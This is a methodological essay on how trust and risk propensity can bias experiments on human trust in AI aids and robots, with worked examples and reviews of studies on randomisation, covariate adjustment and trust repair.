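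Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, credit the statistician Ronald Fisher with the insight that randomisation doesn't make groups equal but lets researchers calculate how far off the result is likely to be. They complain that many people believe it does make groups equal. The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, for instance, tell readers of their manual that a randomised evaluation has eliminated all the other factors that could explain a difference in outcomes.

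So the objection is right about gaps that nobody has measured, but a measured gap gives the experimenter more information to use. Senn illustrates this with a red die and a black die. Before anyone rolls them, the chance of a total of ten is 1 in 12. If the red die lands first and shows a two, ten is impossible, and if it shows a five, the chance is 1 in 6. It would be silly to keep quoting 1 in 12 because it is right on average. A measured trait is like the red die, and everything still unknown about the participants is like the black one.

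Johansson and Nordin discuss a subtler version of the objection, in which Mutz and others argue that the simple difference between conditions remains unbiased even among experiments with a large imbalance. This is true if one counts only the size of the imbalance, because every random assignment that puts the trusting people in one condition has a mirror image that puts them in the other. But the experimenter knows which of the two happened. In Johansson and Nordin's example, the people who get a vaccine are on average a year older than those who don't, and researchers suspect that the vaccine works less well in older people. The equal chance that the vaccinated group would have been a year younger does not make the two groups in this experiment any more comparable.

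Johansson and Nordin also ran a simulation in which the treatment had no effect and a trait explained about half of the variation in the outcome. They drew 1,000 samples of 20 people and tried all 184,756 ways of splitting each sample into two groups of ten. Overall, a simple *t*-test gave a false positive 5% of the time, as it should. But the rate was lower when the groups nearly matched on the trait, and it rose as the gap between them grew.

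The distortion is smaller when the trait is more weakly related to the outcome. For a slope of 0.4 and 20 people per condition, a rough calculation gives a false-positive rate of about 3% when the groups match exactly on the trait and 8% when they differ by half a standard deviation. The shift in the estimated effect is probably a bigger problem than the false positives, especially if other researchers use the estimate to plan studies.

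Such shifts also happen in practice. *The risks and rewards of covariate adjustment in randomized trials* describes MIST2, a trial of a drug combination for fluid around the lungs. Patients who got the drugs happened to start with more fluid than those who got a placebo (an average of 47 against 39, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation). The estimated benefit was 12.3 points when the researchers ignored this gap and 7.6 when they adjusted for it. A gap of that size would be ordinary in the image experiment.

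Reliance is often a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a participant accepts a verdict, so the simple equation for trust fits it less exactly, but the basic problem is the same. In *Assessment and Implication of Prognostic Imbalance in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Chu, Walter and colleagues (2012) study trials with yes-or-no outcomes and warn that chance imbalance can make an effect look too large or too small, particularly in small trials.

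### Gaps that don't come from chance

Significance tests account for chance differences between conditions only if nothing disturbs the random assignment afterwards. The most common disturbance is probably that more people, or different kinds of people, quit in one condition than in another.

Suppose the notes of doubt irritate people who already distrust machines, and the least trusting fifth of that condition drop out. Those who remain have an average propensity 0.35 standard deviations above the other condition's. With a slope of 0.4, this adds 0.14 to the difference in trust. A larger sample would tend to shrink a chance gap in propensity, but not this one. With 20 people per condition, noise would usually hide the added 0.14. With 1,000 per condition, it would be about three times the standard error, so the experimenter would usually find a statistically significant effect that the notes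 didn't cause.

Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that dropout in online experiments is common and differs systematically between conditions. In one of their demonstrations, which Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* describes, 36% of participants who had to justify their views on gun control in writing dropped out, and most of them opposed gun control. Nobody dropped out of the group that didn't have to write. Justifying one's views therefore seemed to increase support for gun control. If 100 people were evenly split on the question and 36 left, 27 of them opponents, support among the rest would be 64%, although nobody had changed their mind.

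The people who quit may also differ in ways that a trust questionnaire would miss. In *Data Replicada #6*, Joe and Leif (2020) repeated a consumer study in which people wrote about either three times when resources were scarce or three things they did last week. All participants then judged the quality of ten computer monitors from their prices alone. As in the original study, quality judgments followed price less closely among people who had written about scarcity. But many more people had quit the scarcity task, and 23.4% of those who remained were careless, compared with 11.1% in the other condition. Careless participants gave haphazard ratings, which weakened the link between price and judged quality. Careful participants showed no sign of the effect.

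One of the two researchers classified participants as careful or careless while knowing which condition each was in, although most cases were obvious. The original authors replied that in their own data, poor answers were about equally common in both conditions. Joe and Leif then ran a follow-up with 2,101 people, half of whom had to do a tedious vowel-counting task before the writing task. The counting task greatly reduced dropout from the writing task but not the difference between conditions, and the two researchers called the whole question inconclusive.

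Carelessness would distort the image experiment too. Suppose careless participants accept every verdict without looking, while careful ones accept 70%. With the same shares of careless people as in the scarcity study, participants in one condition would accept 77% of verdicts and those in the other 73%, even if the notes had no effect. Equal dropout rates wouldn't rule this out, because different kinds of people might leave each condition. If a tenth of the people in each leave, those leaving one might be sceptics and those leaving the other bored students.

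Participants can also undo the balance that random assignment creates without leaving the study. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid 57 software developers $50 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. The developers described more than 800 tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the ones that take longest by hand, the finished tasks would make work without AI look faster than it is.

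Some comparisons are not between randomly assigned groups. If the image-checkers choose their own aid and the wary ones pick the one with notes, their low trust propensity will hide some or all of any increase in trust that the notes cause. The same problem arises if an experimenter tests one aid on students in spring and another on online workers in autumn, or compares results across experiments, as Li and colleagues did to measure the effect of disclosure. It can also arise within a properly randomised study. People choose whether to read the notes, so those who read them and those who don't are not random groups.

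### Balanced groups of unusual people

Suppose now that the forty image-checkers are perfectly balanced and nobody quits. The result can still mislead if the participants are unusual and the effect of the notes depends on their propensity. For example, trusting people might take a note of doubt as a sign of honesty, and wary people as proof that the aid is no good. Let the effect on trust be

*t* = 0.1 + 0.3 × propensity,

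with trust and propensity again in standard deviations and the average person's propensity set at zero.

| Who takes part | Average propensity | Average effect of the notes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusting volunteers | +1 | +0.4 |
| A cross-section of the public | 0 | +0.1 |
| Wary people | −1 | −0.2 |

An experiment with the trusting volunteers would correctly find that the notes raise *their* trust by 0.4, but that estimate is four times too high for the public and has the wrong sign for wary people. Deaton and Cartwright write that when effects vary between people, the average is only as good as the sample it came from. Senn likewise distinguishes what a treatment did in a trial from what it will do elsewhere. That prediction takes strong assumptions, and is much less certain than the trial's statistical uncertainty suggests.

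If the effect is the same for everyone, an unrepresentative sample biases the estimate much less. Trusting volunteers would raise trust ratings equally in both conditions, so the difference between conditions would still be right. One exception is when ratings are already near the top of the scale. Volunteers who rate their trust in the aid 6.8 out of 7 without notes can hardly rate it higher with notes, so the experiment will underestimate the effect on people with more moderate opinions.

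Some evidence suggests that people's prior attitudes can change how they respond to a machine's behaviour. In *Having the Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert had 100 people check boxes that a robot fetched in a virtual warehouse. The robot picked the wrong box three times out of ten. Depending on the condition, it then apologised, denied the error, explained it, promised to do better or said nothing. People's prior attitudes to working with robots affected how well these responses limited the loss of trust, most noticeably for promises and after the second error. Attitude to robots isn't the same as trust propensity, which the researchers measured separately as a control variable. Volunteers for a robot study plausibly like robots more than most people do, so an experiment like this one could easily give a misleading estimate of how well a promise would work on everybody else.

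There is little direct evidence on how volunteers differ from other people in trust propensity, but they seem to differ in other ways. In *Research Participant Selection Bias in the Workshop Using Socially Assistive Robots* (2023), researchers posted notices to 100 households in a Japanese town, and 20 older people came to a workshop on robots. They scored 1.09 points higher on openness to new experiences, on a 7-point scale, than a national reference group. The comparison isn't ideal, because the reference group was 49 women aged 80 to 84, while the participants had an average age of about 75 and nearly half were men. Only one of the 20 was socially isolated, although about 38% of older Japanese people are, which would be seven or eight in a group that size. The workshop therefore largely missed the isolated people for whom such robots are often designed, and whose reactions matter most.

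METR had a similar problem before it assigned any tasks. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. This removes the people and tasks for which AI probably helps most, though it doesn't unbalance the two conditions. METR estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for developers who had also taken part in an earlier study and by 4% for new recruits, but both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger. Lower pay than in the earlier study may also have put some developers off.

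A sample of similar people also makes it hard to discover whether an effect depends on a trait. If all the image-checkers have high propensity, the experimenter never sees how wary people react to the notes. If the volunteers' propensity scores do vary, but with half the standard deviation of the public's, the experimenter needs four times as many participants to estimate equally precisely how the effect changes with propensity.

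## How should an experiment control for these traits?

An experimenter can balance trust propensity when assigning people to conditions, have each person experience every condition, or adjust for the trait in the analysis. These methods are better than the significance test many experimenters use to check for uneven groups. When they find no significant difference in average trust propensity across conditions, they conclude that the trait can't explain their results, but the test doesn't rule that out.

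### Testing whether the groups differ

With 20 people per condition, a gap in average propensity between conditions has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant. A gap just below that would pass the test, but with the slope of 0.4 from the earlier example, it would shift the difference in trust by about 0.26, which is more than the 0.2 that the notes of doubt added.

Larger samples don't fix the problem with the test. Senn (1989) concludes in *Covariate imbalance and random allocation in clinical trials* that imbalance distorts significance tests as much in large studies as in small ones. With 2,000 people per condition, the largest gap that passes the test is only 0.06, and it shifts the difference in trust by 0.025. But the standard error is smaller too, so the shift is still about 0.8 standard errors, the same as in the smaller sample.

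If a computer assigned people to groups at random, any difference in these traits between the groups arose by chance, so it makes no sense to test whether it did. Senn's *Testing for baseline balance in clinical trials* (1994) calls such testing "philosophically unsound, of no practical value and potentially misleading".

Mutz, Pemantle and Pham (2017), in *The perils of balance testing in experimental design*, give examples from several fields. In one management study, the researchers found no significant differences in age, education or experience, and took this as proof that their assignment had been random. But randomness depends on the procedure, so shuffling a list is random even if the groups turn out lopsided, while sorting people by hand isn't, even if the groups look alike.

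Balance tests can still help detect faults in an experiment. A programming error might assign everyone who signs up in the morning to the same condition, or more people might quit one condition than the other. If chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one only once in 10,000 experiments, it is worth looking for a fault. Mutz and colleagues accept this use, but they know of only one case in which a balance test helped to reveal faulty randomisation. In most other cases, a description of the procedure would have been enough.

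They object even to the table of baseline averages that many medical journals require, because readers don't know what to do with it. *Reporting baseline variables* (Christensen, Reito and colleagues, 2026) recommends such a table, as long as it only describes the groups and the researchers chose its contents in advance. The table seems worth printing for trust experiments, because a reader who knows the gap in propensity and the slope can multiply them to estimate roughly how far the result may have shifted.

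### Balancing the groups in advance

In stratified assignment, the experimenter divides people into groups by their scores and randomises within each group. For example, the forty image-checkers could fill in the propensity questionnaire a week before the experiment. The experimenter splits them into the twenty highest and twenty lowest scorers, and randomly picks ten from each half to receive the aid with notes. This reduces the chance that the two conditions' average scores differ by more than half a standard deviation from one in nine to about one in 100.

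Some imbalance can remain because people within each half still differ. Pairing people with neighbouring scores and tossing a coin within each pair removes most of it. The standard deviation of the gap falls from 0.32 without balancing to 0.19 with two halves and about 0.04 with pairs.

Stratifying on many characteristics can leave too few people in each group. Splitting people in two on each of four characteristics would put an average of 2.5 image-checkers in each of 16 groups. *Study design*, a guide to clinical trials, therefore advises stratifying on only a few major factors. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a reporting guideline for randomised trials, suggests that some form of balancing may be useful in trials with fewer than about 200 people. Most of the trust experiments described so far are in that range or not far above it.

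Minimisation can handle more characteristics and works even when participants arrive one at a time. Suppose the next image-checker has high trust propensity and low risk propensity. The condition with notes already has six people with high trust propensity and five with low risk propensity, and the other has four and five. Adding the newcomer to the first condition would make the conditions differ by three and one, totalling four. Adding them to the second would make the differences one and one, totalling two, so the newcomer goes there.

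*An investigation of minimisation criteria* explains that someone who knows the earlier assignments could predict the next one, so researchers usually add some randomness, such as an 80% probability of assigning the favoured condition. Simulations by McPherson, Campbell and Elbourne (2013), in *Investigating the relationship between predictability and imbalance in minimisation*, suggest that this randomness has relatively little effect on the overall balance. Prediction is a serious worry in medicine, where a doctor might hold back a patient until the preferred treatment comes up, but it matters less in an online experiment where software recruits and assigns everyone.

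A third option is to draw a complete assignment, check the gap, and draw again if it is too large. Mutz and colleagues accept this if the experimenter sets the rule beforehand, such as "redraw if the gap exceeds 0.1".

After balancing on a trait, the experimenter should still include it in the analysis. Kahan and Morris (2011) found in *Stratified randomisation* that leaving it out makes the standard error too large. Balancing removes propensity's influence on the difference between conditions, but people within each condition still vary because of propensity, and an ordinary test bases its standard error on that variation. This is why the false-positive rate in the earlier calculation fell to about 3% when the groups matched exactly. Leaving the trait out also makes the test miss more real effects.

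### Comparing people with themselves

In a within-subjects design, each participant works with both aids. Let *P* be a person's propensity, *g* its effect on trust without notes, and *m* the amount by which the effect of the notes changes with each unit of propensity. Then, leaving out random noise,

trust with notes = *a* + *t* + (*g* + *m*) × *P*

trust without notes = *a* + *g* × *P*

difference = *t* + *m* × *P*.

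The *g* drops out, along with the effect of anything else that stays the same, such as eyesight. But *m* remains, so an experiment with only the trusting volunteers from the earlier example would still overestimate the effect on the public.

Experience with the first aid can also affect how participants respond to the second. For example, someone used to seeing notes of doubt may take their absence as a sign of confidence. Starting half the participants with each aid keeps the order from favouring either aid on average, but it doesn't remove this carryover. If the carryover is likely to be strong, a between-subjects design that adjusts for the traits is safer.

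### Adjusting in the analysis

Regression adjustment estimates how strongly propensity predicts trust among people in the same condition, and uses that slope, *b*, to remove the effect of the gap:

adjusted difference = observed difference − *b* × (gap in propensity).

If the observed difference is 0.4, the slope is 0.4 and the group with notes is half a standard deviation more trusting, the adjusted difference is 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

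The adjustment also makes the estimate more precise, even if there is no gap. A covariate that correlates at 0.4 with trust leaves 84% of the variance unexplained, so 40 people provide about as much information as 48 would without the adjustment. The gain is much smaller for reliance, since a correlation of 0.1 leaves 99% of the variance unexplained.

Measuring the outcome itself before the treatment may help more. All forty people could use the aid without notes for ten images and rate their trust, and then half of them could start seeing notes. If early and later ratings correlated at 0.7, adjusting for the early ratings would leave 51% of the variance in the later ones. *Repeated Measures Designs in Survey Experiments*, a 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, found that measuring the outcome both before and after treatment greatly improved precision without biasing the estimated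 effect.

The statistician David Freedman made the best-known objection to regression adjustment. In *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments* (2008) and a companion paper, he pointed out that random assignment doesn't make the regression's assumptions true. If the treatment's effect varies between people, adjustment can make the estimate less precise and its standard error wrong. Adjustment also introduces a small bias, which matters mainly in small samples.

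An extreme case shows how adjustment can make an estimate worse. Suppose 10 people get notes and 90 don't. Trust doesn't depend on propensity among those with notes, but rises by 0.8 for each standard deviation of propensity among those without. The larger group's average propensity is always close to the overall average, so each standard deviation of difference in average propensity between the groups shifts the simple difference in trust by only 0.08. Ordinary regression uses one slope for everybody, which will be about 0.72 because most people are in the group without notes. It therefore subtracts nine times as much as it should.

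Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, showed that the problem mostly goes away in large samples if each condition has its own slope. The regression is

trust = *a* + *t* × notes + *g* × (*P* − average *P*) + *m* × notes × (*P* − average *P*) + noise,

where *t* is the effect on a person of average propensity. With this equation, adjustment can't reduce precision in large samples, and a "robust" standard error, which most statistics programs offer, gives valid confidence intervals. If the two conditions are the same size, even ordinary regression is safe in large samples. In the example, the right slope and the one that regression uses would both be 0.4.

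Twenty people per condition isn't a large sample, so a small experiment should have equal groups and only one or two covariates. Lin agrees with Freedman that researchers should report the simple difference between conditions first. It is easier to understand, and it shows readers that the result doesn't depend on a convenient choice of covariates.

### Choosing covariates

Some researchers measure many traits and adjust only for those that differ significantly between conditions. Mutz and colleagues show that choosing covariates in advance is always at least as good. With two groups, they find that adjusting for a trait improves the estimate if

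explained variance ÷ unexplained variance > 1 ÷ [*N* × (1 − *r*²)],

where the left side describes how well the trait predicts the outcome, *N* is the total number of people and *r* is the correlation between the trait and the condition. With 40 people and no gap, the trait has to correlate with the outcome at about 0.156. A gap of 0.64 standard deviations *raises* this to about 0.164, because it becomes harder to tell the trait's effect from the treatment's. So a gap is no reason to add a weak covariate, and a trait that correlates at 0.4 with trust belongs in the analysis either way.

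Mutz and colleagues think that a planned analysis without the covariate is less precise but no less credible. Senn disagrees, for the reason shown in the example of the two dice. But they give much the same practical advice, which is to decide before the experiment which covariates should predict the outcome and include them whatever the gap turns out to be.

Choosing covariates by whether they significantly predict the *outcome* isn't much better. With 40 people, a trait whose true correlation with trust is 0.4 would fail that test about one time in four. Trying several analyses and reporting the most favourable is worse. If the notes have no effect, reporting the more favourable of the adjusted and unadjusted results raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 7%. With ten available covariates, there are 1,024 possible sets.

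For the image experiment, propensity to trust machines is an obvious trait to control for. Risk propensity is worth including if participants can pay for a safe option, such as a check that always reveals the right answer. If risk propensity doesn't matter, including it increases the variance of the estimate by only about 3% with 40 people.

### Error in the scores

Adjustment works less well if people's scores contain a lot of random error. In the earlier example where wary people quit one condition, a real gap in propensity of 0.35 standard deviations added 0.14 to the difference in trust. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, errors in the scores reduce the estimated slope from 0.4 to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The average gap in scores is still 0.35, so the adjustment removes about 0.10 and leaves about 0.04, or 30% of the shift, even in a large sample.

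Chance gaps are less of a problem. When random assignment is intact, part of any gap in the scores comes from errors in people's answers. An observed gap of 0.5 reflects a real gap of 0.35 on average, so the reduced slope is the right one to use. The adjustment still leaves some real imbalance in any one experiment, but this is as likely to favour one condition as the other, and the standard error accounts for it.

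A more reliable questionnaire helps in both cases. An experimenter who adjusts for risk propensity using a behavioural task with a reliability of 0.25 would leave about three-quarters of a real gap uncorrected.

### Why people should answer before they meet the agent

A covariate can correct for differences that existed before the experiment only if the treatment hasn't changed the covariate. Suppose the notes of doubt reduce trust in the aid by 0.3, and also make people answer general questions about machines more warily, lowering their propensity scores by 0.3. If participants fill in the propensity questionnaire after the treatment, the experimenter will adjust for that gap as if it had existed beforehand. If trust rises by 0.4 for each point of propensity, the adjustment hides 0.12 of the real effect.

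Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can also create differences between groups that were comparable. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) demonstrated this in an experiment with over 1,100 people. Participants read about a Colorado judge, and half also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. They then rated how likely they were to vote to keep her in office, on a four-point scale, and afterwards how liberal or conservative she seemed.

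| Analysis | Estimated effect of the Trump endorsement |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone, no adjustment | −0.21 |
| Adjusted for how far people's politics seemed from the judge's | −0.06 |
| Only people who saw her politics as close to their own | +0.26 |
| Only people who saw her politics as further away | −0.46 |

Only the first row gives a valid estimate of the effect. The endorsement made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her were more conservative in the endorsement group than in the other group. The third row therefore compares conservatives with moderates, which explains why the effect seems to change sign.

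Montgomery and colleagues found this mistake in 35 of 75 experimental papers in three leading political science journals. They add that researchers can't rule out the problem by finding no significant difference in the covariate between conditions, since a small effect could go undetected, or the treatment could raise some people's scores and lower others'. Dropping people who fail an attention check given after the treatment causes the same problem.

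### A robot that discouraged risk

*Robots to the rescue* (Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues, 2025) shows how the timing can leave a result open to two interpretations. In the experiment, 172 students played the balloon task, in which each pump earns money but may burst the balloon. Some played alone, while others played beside a humanoid robot that either encouraged them to continue ("Why did you stop pumping?") or urged caution ("I think you are risking too much").

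Students with the discouraging robot pumped about 37% less than those who played alone. The encouraging robot made no significant difference. After the game, everyone rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 7. The average was 4.07 for those who had played alone and 3.52 in each robot group, a significant difference (*p* = 0.04).

Gummerum and colleagues concluded that randomisation had failed to balance the groups' risk attitudes. That is possible, since chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one experiment in 25. But the students rated their risk attitudes after the robot had commented on their decisions, which may have changed how they saw themselves. The discouraged students could have inferred from their own play that they were cautious. This wouldn't explain the equally low ratings in the encouraged group, who pumped about as much as those who played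 alone. Being questioned by a robot might have lowered the ratings in both groups. The data can't distinguish these explanations, but ratings from before the game could have.

The main result holds either way. Adjusting for the ratings left the estimated effect of the discouraging robot unchanged. In the analysis, one extra point of risk attitude was associated with about 5% more pumps, so a gap of 0.55 points would account for a difference of only about 3%. A difference that small is unlikely to have hidden a large effect of the encouraging robot, even if a single question understates the importance of risk attitude.

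The study's planned moderator, students' impression of the robot, has the same timing problem because students reported it after the game. Students with a better impression of the discouraging robot pumped less, which Gummerum and colleagues take to mean that a positive attitude increases the robot's influence. But students may have come to like the robot because they had followed its advice.

### Does asking first influence people?

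Asking participants about trust before the treatment could make them think harder about whether the aid deserves it, which may change how they respond to the treatment. Asking afterwards lets the treatment change their answers. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe this trade-off in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* and show that, without further assumptions, neither order can establish even whether a trait strengthens or weakens an effect.

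The assumptions behind asking first seem easier to accept. If the questions make everyone a little warier, trust falls equally in both conditions, so the difference between them stays the same. The difference is wrong only if the questions change the effect of the notes, for instance by making people read them more carefully.

The available evidence also suggests that such effects are usually small. Blackwell and colleagues describe a study by Sheagley and Clifford that found similar results whether moderators were measured just before the treatment or in an earlier survey. In Schrills, Franke and colleagues' (2026) *Questioning trust in AI research*, 149 people answered a short or long trust questionnaire at different points in a task with AI advice. Neither the timing nor the length affected how they used the advice, but with about 75 people on each side of a comparison, the study could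 reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or larger. The questionnaire also asked about trust in the AI, not trust propensity.

The safest approach is to measure both traits in a separate session a few days before the task, since they are stable enough for that. Some people won't return for the second session, but they drop out before being assigned to a condition, so their absence can't unbalance the groups. If there is only one session, the experimenter can put unrelated questions between the questionnaire and the task. To check whether answering the questionnaire first still affects the task, the experimenter can randomly assign participants to answer it before or after the task and compare the two groups.

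### Testing whether a trait changes the effect

To test whether propensity moderates the effect of the notes, the experimenter estimates *m* in Lin's equation, which is the change in that effect for each standard deviation increase in propensity.

Researchers should test directly whether the effect differs with propensity, using people's full scores. A common shortcut is to test the effect separately in trusting and wary people, and researchers may conclude that propensity matters if the effect is significant in only one group. But the two effects might be 0.45 and 0.35, with only the first large enough to be significant. Splitting scores into "high" and "low" also wastes information, and the experiment would need over 50% more people to compensate.

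Even a good test needs a large sample. The next table gives the total number of people needed for an 80% chance of a significant result, assuming two conditions of equal size and a covariate that correlates with trust at 0.4.

| What the experiment is meant to detect | People needed |
| --- | --- |
| An average effect of 0.4 | 165 |
| A change in the effect of 0.2 per standard deviation of propensity | 660 |
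| The same change, with a questionnaire whose reliability is 0.7 | 940 |
| A change of 0.1 per standard deviation | 2,640 |

The standard error of *m* is about the same as that of *t*, but *m* is often smaller, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. In an experiment in Kenya that Blackwell and colleagues reanalysed, a campaign speech about land seemed to increase support for a candidate by 25 to 50 percentage points more among people who felt insecure about their land. Even this difference was significant only when the researchers combined both halves of a sample of 375. A trust experiment with 40 people that finds no moderation therefore provides almost no evidence about whether moderation exists.

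A significant *m* also doesn't show that propensity itself causes people to react differently to the notes. The experimenter doesn't assign propensity, so more trusting people may also be younger or more used to such software. *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (Bansak, 2017) addresses this problem. Adding the other characteristics and their interactions with the condition can help, but only for those the experimenter has measured. The cause may not matter for predicting how different people will react to the notes, but it does matter to someone who hopes to change those reactions by changing people's propensity.

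### What to report

A report of a trust experiment should let readers check the following:

- How the experimenter assigned people to conditions, including any stratification or minimisation.
- Which questionnaires measured the traits, how reliable they were in this sample, and whether people answered before or after meeting the agent.
- Which covariates the experimenter chose, why, and whether this was before seeing the results.
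- The average and standard deviation of each trait in each condition, without significance tests.
- How many people left each condition, and the trait scores of those who left and those who stayed.
- The difference between conditions with and without adjustment, each with a confidence interval.
- For any moderator, the estimated interaction with its confidence interval, and whether the experimenter had planned the test.

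## What have experiments on agent behaviour found when they took these traits into account?

Three experiments measured trust propensity before varying an agent's behaviour, and they give little sign that the trait explained the effects attributed to that behaviour. In the first, trust propensity didn't predict how well people judged when to use an AI that disclosed possible bias. In the second, it was almost equal in the group whose robot worked and the group whose robot failed. In the third, where a robot apologised or made promises after its errors, trust propensity did predict how much trust people lost, but the robot's words made no significant difference on average. None of the three experiments measured risk propensity.

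### An agent that discloses possible bias

In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) had 160 people estimate the calories in photographed meals over 15 rounds. In each round, participants picked one of four answers, saw an AI's answer and its explanation, and ticked a box if they thought the AI could estimate better than they could. They then chose whose answer to submit, and gained 10 points if it was right or lost 10 if it was wrong. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 rounds.

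Participants were randomly assigned to four groups of 40, which differed only in the AI's explanations. In the baseline group, the AI gave its data source, its calorie count and its answer. The "honesty" explanations added how uncertain the AI was, and the "transparency" explanations added how it had reached its answer. The "fairness" explanations disclosed possible bias. For a Madras curry, for instance, the AI disclosed that the people who had labelled the ingredients were all Western and that none was listed as a chef.

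Mehrotra and colleagues classified each round by comparing whom the participant expected to do better, whose answer the participant submitted, and whose answer was closer to the truth.

| Expected to do better | Answer submitted | If that answer was at least as good | If it was worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | AI's | Appropriate trust | Over-trust |
| Participant | Own | Appropriate trust | Under-trust |
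| AI | Own | Inconsistent, good outcome | Inconsistent, bad outcome |
| Participant | AI's | Inconsistent, good outcome | Inconsistent, bad outcome |

These categories combine trust with reliance. If a participant expects to do better alone but submits the AI's worse answer, they have over-relied on the AI without over-trusting it, so the round counts as inconsistent.

The next table gives the share of rounds in each category. The last column is the sum of the two categories in which people submitted the better answer or an equally good one.

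| Explanation | Appropriate trust | Over-trust | Under-trust | Inconsistent, good | Inconsistent, bad | Good choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 42% | 5% | 12% | 33% | 8% | 75% |
| Honesty | 43% | 5% | 16% | 29% | 7% | 72% |
| Transparency | 41% | 7% | 15% | 30% | 7% | 71% |
| Fairness | 55% | 9% | 9% | 22% | 6% | 77% |

Fairness explanations, which disclosed possible bias, raised appropriate trust from 42% to 55% of rounds, a highly significant difference. Honesty and transparency explanations of about the same length made no clear difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gain.

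However, people's choices hardly improved. They chose well in 77% of rounds with the fairness explanations and 75% at baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who submitted the AI's answer every time would have chosen well in at least 73% of rounds. The main change was that people more often submitted the answer of whoever they had said was better, themselves or the AI. Some of the inconsistency at baseline may come from the tick box, because leaving it empty seems to have counted as expecting to do better than the AI, even if the participant had simply skipped it.

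Participants answered Frazier and colleagues' questions about trust propensity before the task. Mehrotra and colleagues tested whether adding the scores improved their statistical model, using AIC, a measure that falls when a model fits the data better but rises by 2 for each added variable. Adding trust propensity raised the AIC for appropriate trust from 3,037.5 to 3,039.3. This means the trait improved the fit by only 0.2, and a significant improvement would have needed about 3.8. Trust propensity didn't significantly improve the fit for any other category either, and Mehrotra and colleagues left it out of the model.

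They don't report the average propensity in each group, but a difference between the groups would hardly have mattered, since propensity barely predicted the outcome. This isn't surprising when the outcome is appropriate trust, because trusting readily helps people when the AI is better than they are and hurts them when it is worse.

More surprisingly, trust propensity also failed to predict trust itself, which participants rated from 0 to 100 after every round. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that the trait mattered less as people gained experience, or that it affects behaviour more than beliefs. A simpler explanation may be that the questionnaire measures propensity to trust other people, so it would have missed a difference between the groups in propensity to trust machines.

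The honesty explanations did best. In the fitted model, people who saw them trusted the AI about 8 points more on that 100-point scale than the baseline group did after a wrong answer, and about 3 points more after a right one, so admitting uncertainty seems to have reduced the effect of errors on trust. However, the model also adjusts for how useful people found each explanation, and the explanations could have changed those ratings.

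Mehrotra and colleagues list risk among the factors they controlled, because everybody could gain or lose the same number of points. But people can differ in their willingness to take risks even when the stakes are equal, and the study didn't measure risk propensity. That trait shouldn't matter much in this task, since a wrong answer lost the same number of points whoever had given it. Still, one participant who thought the AI was better at a dish submitted their own answer, explaining, "I do not want to lose any points."

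### A robot that starts to fail

An agent's failures can have much larger effects than its explanations. Bouman (2022), in *Exploring the Effect of Automation Failure on the Human's Trustworthiness*, had 54 people play a computer game in which they and a robot moved boxes to a drop-off area. (Centeio Jorge and others published this master's thesis as an article in 2023.) Everyone first played with a robot that worked properly. In the second game, 27 kept that robot, and the other 27 got one programmed to break eight boxes, put four in the wrong place and go for three in the wrong order.

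Bouman used people's answers to a short questionnaire to balance the two groups on age, gender and gaming experience. This isn't the same as random assignment, so the groups might have differed in trust propensity, but their averages were close. Everyone answered Merritt and others' questions about machines before the first game. The group whose robot kept working averaged 3.55 out of 5, and the group whose robot failed averaged 3.62. Bouman reports that this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.76). It was also less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is better evidence that the groups matched.

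Between the two games, trust in the robot fell by 0.14 points on a 5-point scale when the robot kept working and by 2.70 points when it failed. The robot's failures caused the larger drop. Even if each extra point of trust propensity added a full point of trust, the groups' difference in propensity would account for only 0.07 points. That difference is also in the wrong direction, because the people who lost the most trust had started out slightly more trusting. Bouman also compared each person's trust with their own trust after the first game, so any stable difference in level between the groups cancels out.

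The failures also led people to ask the robot for help less often (4.9 times per game, down from 7.0) and to take longer to come when it called. Their typical response time rose from about 6 to 16 seconds, with a 30-second penalty for ignoring a call. The other group responded faster in the second game than in the first.

Bouman interprets these changes as people becoming less trustworthy teammates. Part of the change may be good play, because carrying boxes with a robot that drops them loses points. Of the 27 people with the failing robot, 22 cited its performance or their lack of trust in it as a reason for changing strategy.

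### Can a robot repair trust with words?

A *trust violation* is an event that damages trust, such as an error or a broken promise. *Trust repair* is the agent's attempt to restore trust afterwards, usually by apologising, denying the error, explaining it or promising to do better. Esterwood and Robert reviewed earlier studies of trust repair by robots and found little agreement among their results. Of seven studies of apologies, three found that they repaired trust, three found that they didn't, and one found that they made things worse.

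Esterwood and Robert suspected that the results were mixed because people react differently, so they included people's attitudes to robots in their warehouse experiment. Small studies of a weak effect would also produce mixed results, even if everyone reacted the same way.

Each of the five groups had 20 people. The robot made three errors. Before the task, participants answered six attitude questions, such as whether they would enjoy working with a robot, and Jessup and others' questions about propensity to trust automated agents. The analysis covered how much trust people lost after each error. It adjusted for trust propensity and tested whether the effect of the robot's response depended on attitude. The table shows the *p*-values.

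| Predictor of lost trust | First error | Second error | Third error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot's response | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Trust propensity | 0.008 | Below 0.01 | 0.008 |
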